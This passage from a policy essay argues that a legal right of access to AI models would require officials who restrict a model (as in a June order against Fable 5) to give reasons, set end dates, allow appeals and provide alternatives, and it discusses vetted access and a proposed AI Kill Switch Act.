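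The reply is weaker if the minimum has to keep pace with the best. The committee defines the quality that people are entitled to as "the most advanced, up-to-date and generally accepted and verifiable science available". This is better read as a right to the most advanced technology that has passed reasonable tests, much as patients are entitled to new medicines after regulators approve them. The words "most advanced" alone would give everyone a claim to frontier models, but a model that is three days old can hardly be "generally accepted and verifiable", and the same paragraph calls for regulation and certification where necessary.

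How much a safety restriction affects a rising minimum depends on how the law ties that minimum to the frontier. If the guaranteed model may be up to a year behind the best one, officials can hold a new model back for three months without breaking the promise. But if they hold it back for two years while vetted firms use it, they can keep the promise only by not counting the model those firms have. The state would then have created an advantage for Maria's landlord. Vetting firms for a particular purpose reduces this problem. A law firm that gets a strong model to test its own network should not also be able to use it in her eviction case.

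The reply also fails for people who defend computer systems. A town's water company cannot control which model attackers use, and if they have a strong one, an older model may miss the flaws they find. Still, this is hardly a reason to give every resident the strongest model. Residents have a claim to safe water and a working hospital, and the state can meet it by giving vetted access to the people who run those services. Defenders therefore need a way to get vetted more than they need the model to be on general sale, and a clinic's technician should be able to apply as easily as a bank.

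### What the right adds to a justified limit

Even where a restriction is justified, a right of access would require officials to give reasons for it. Some security evidence must stay secret because publishing it would help attackers, but a judge can examine it in private and the public can read a summary. In June, a summary could have told users what kind of harm officials feared and what would count as fixing the problem.

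A restriction would also need an end date, because the committee accepts backward steps only for as long as they are necessary. An order could expire after 30 days, for example, unless officials went back to a judge with fresh evidence. End dates suit AI particularly well because a model that is uniquely dangerous when it is restricted may be no more dangerous than other models six months later.

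Users would be able to appeal too. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose product was built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a "contractual right" to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the export statutes. Someone using a free service would have found it much harder to show a contractual right. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. A right of access could let users ask for a ruling even after a suspension ended, and that ruling would settle what officials may do next time.

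This will matter more if Congress makes such shutdowns easier. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. That is a sensible precaution, since a company that cannot turn off a dangerous model puts people at risk. But the easier it is to turn a model off, the greater the need for rules about who may order a shutdown and how soon a judge must review the order.

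Finally, people would be entitled to an alternative. Within the United States this could be an older model, another company's service or, for someone with a court hearing that week, a lawyer. Foreigners are in a weaker position because they can rarely sue in American courts over American security policy. After the June order, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". Foreigners' own governments would owe them the alternative, and could provide it by running the guaranteed service on an open-weight model hosted at home, which would have kept working throughout June.
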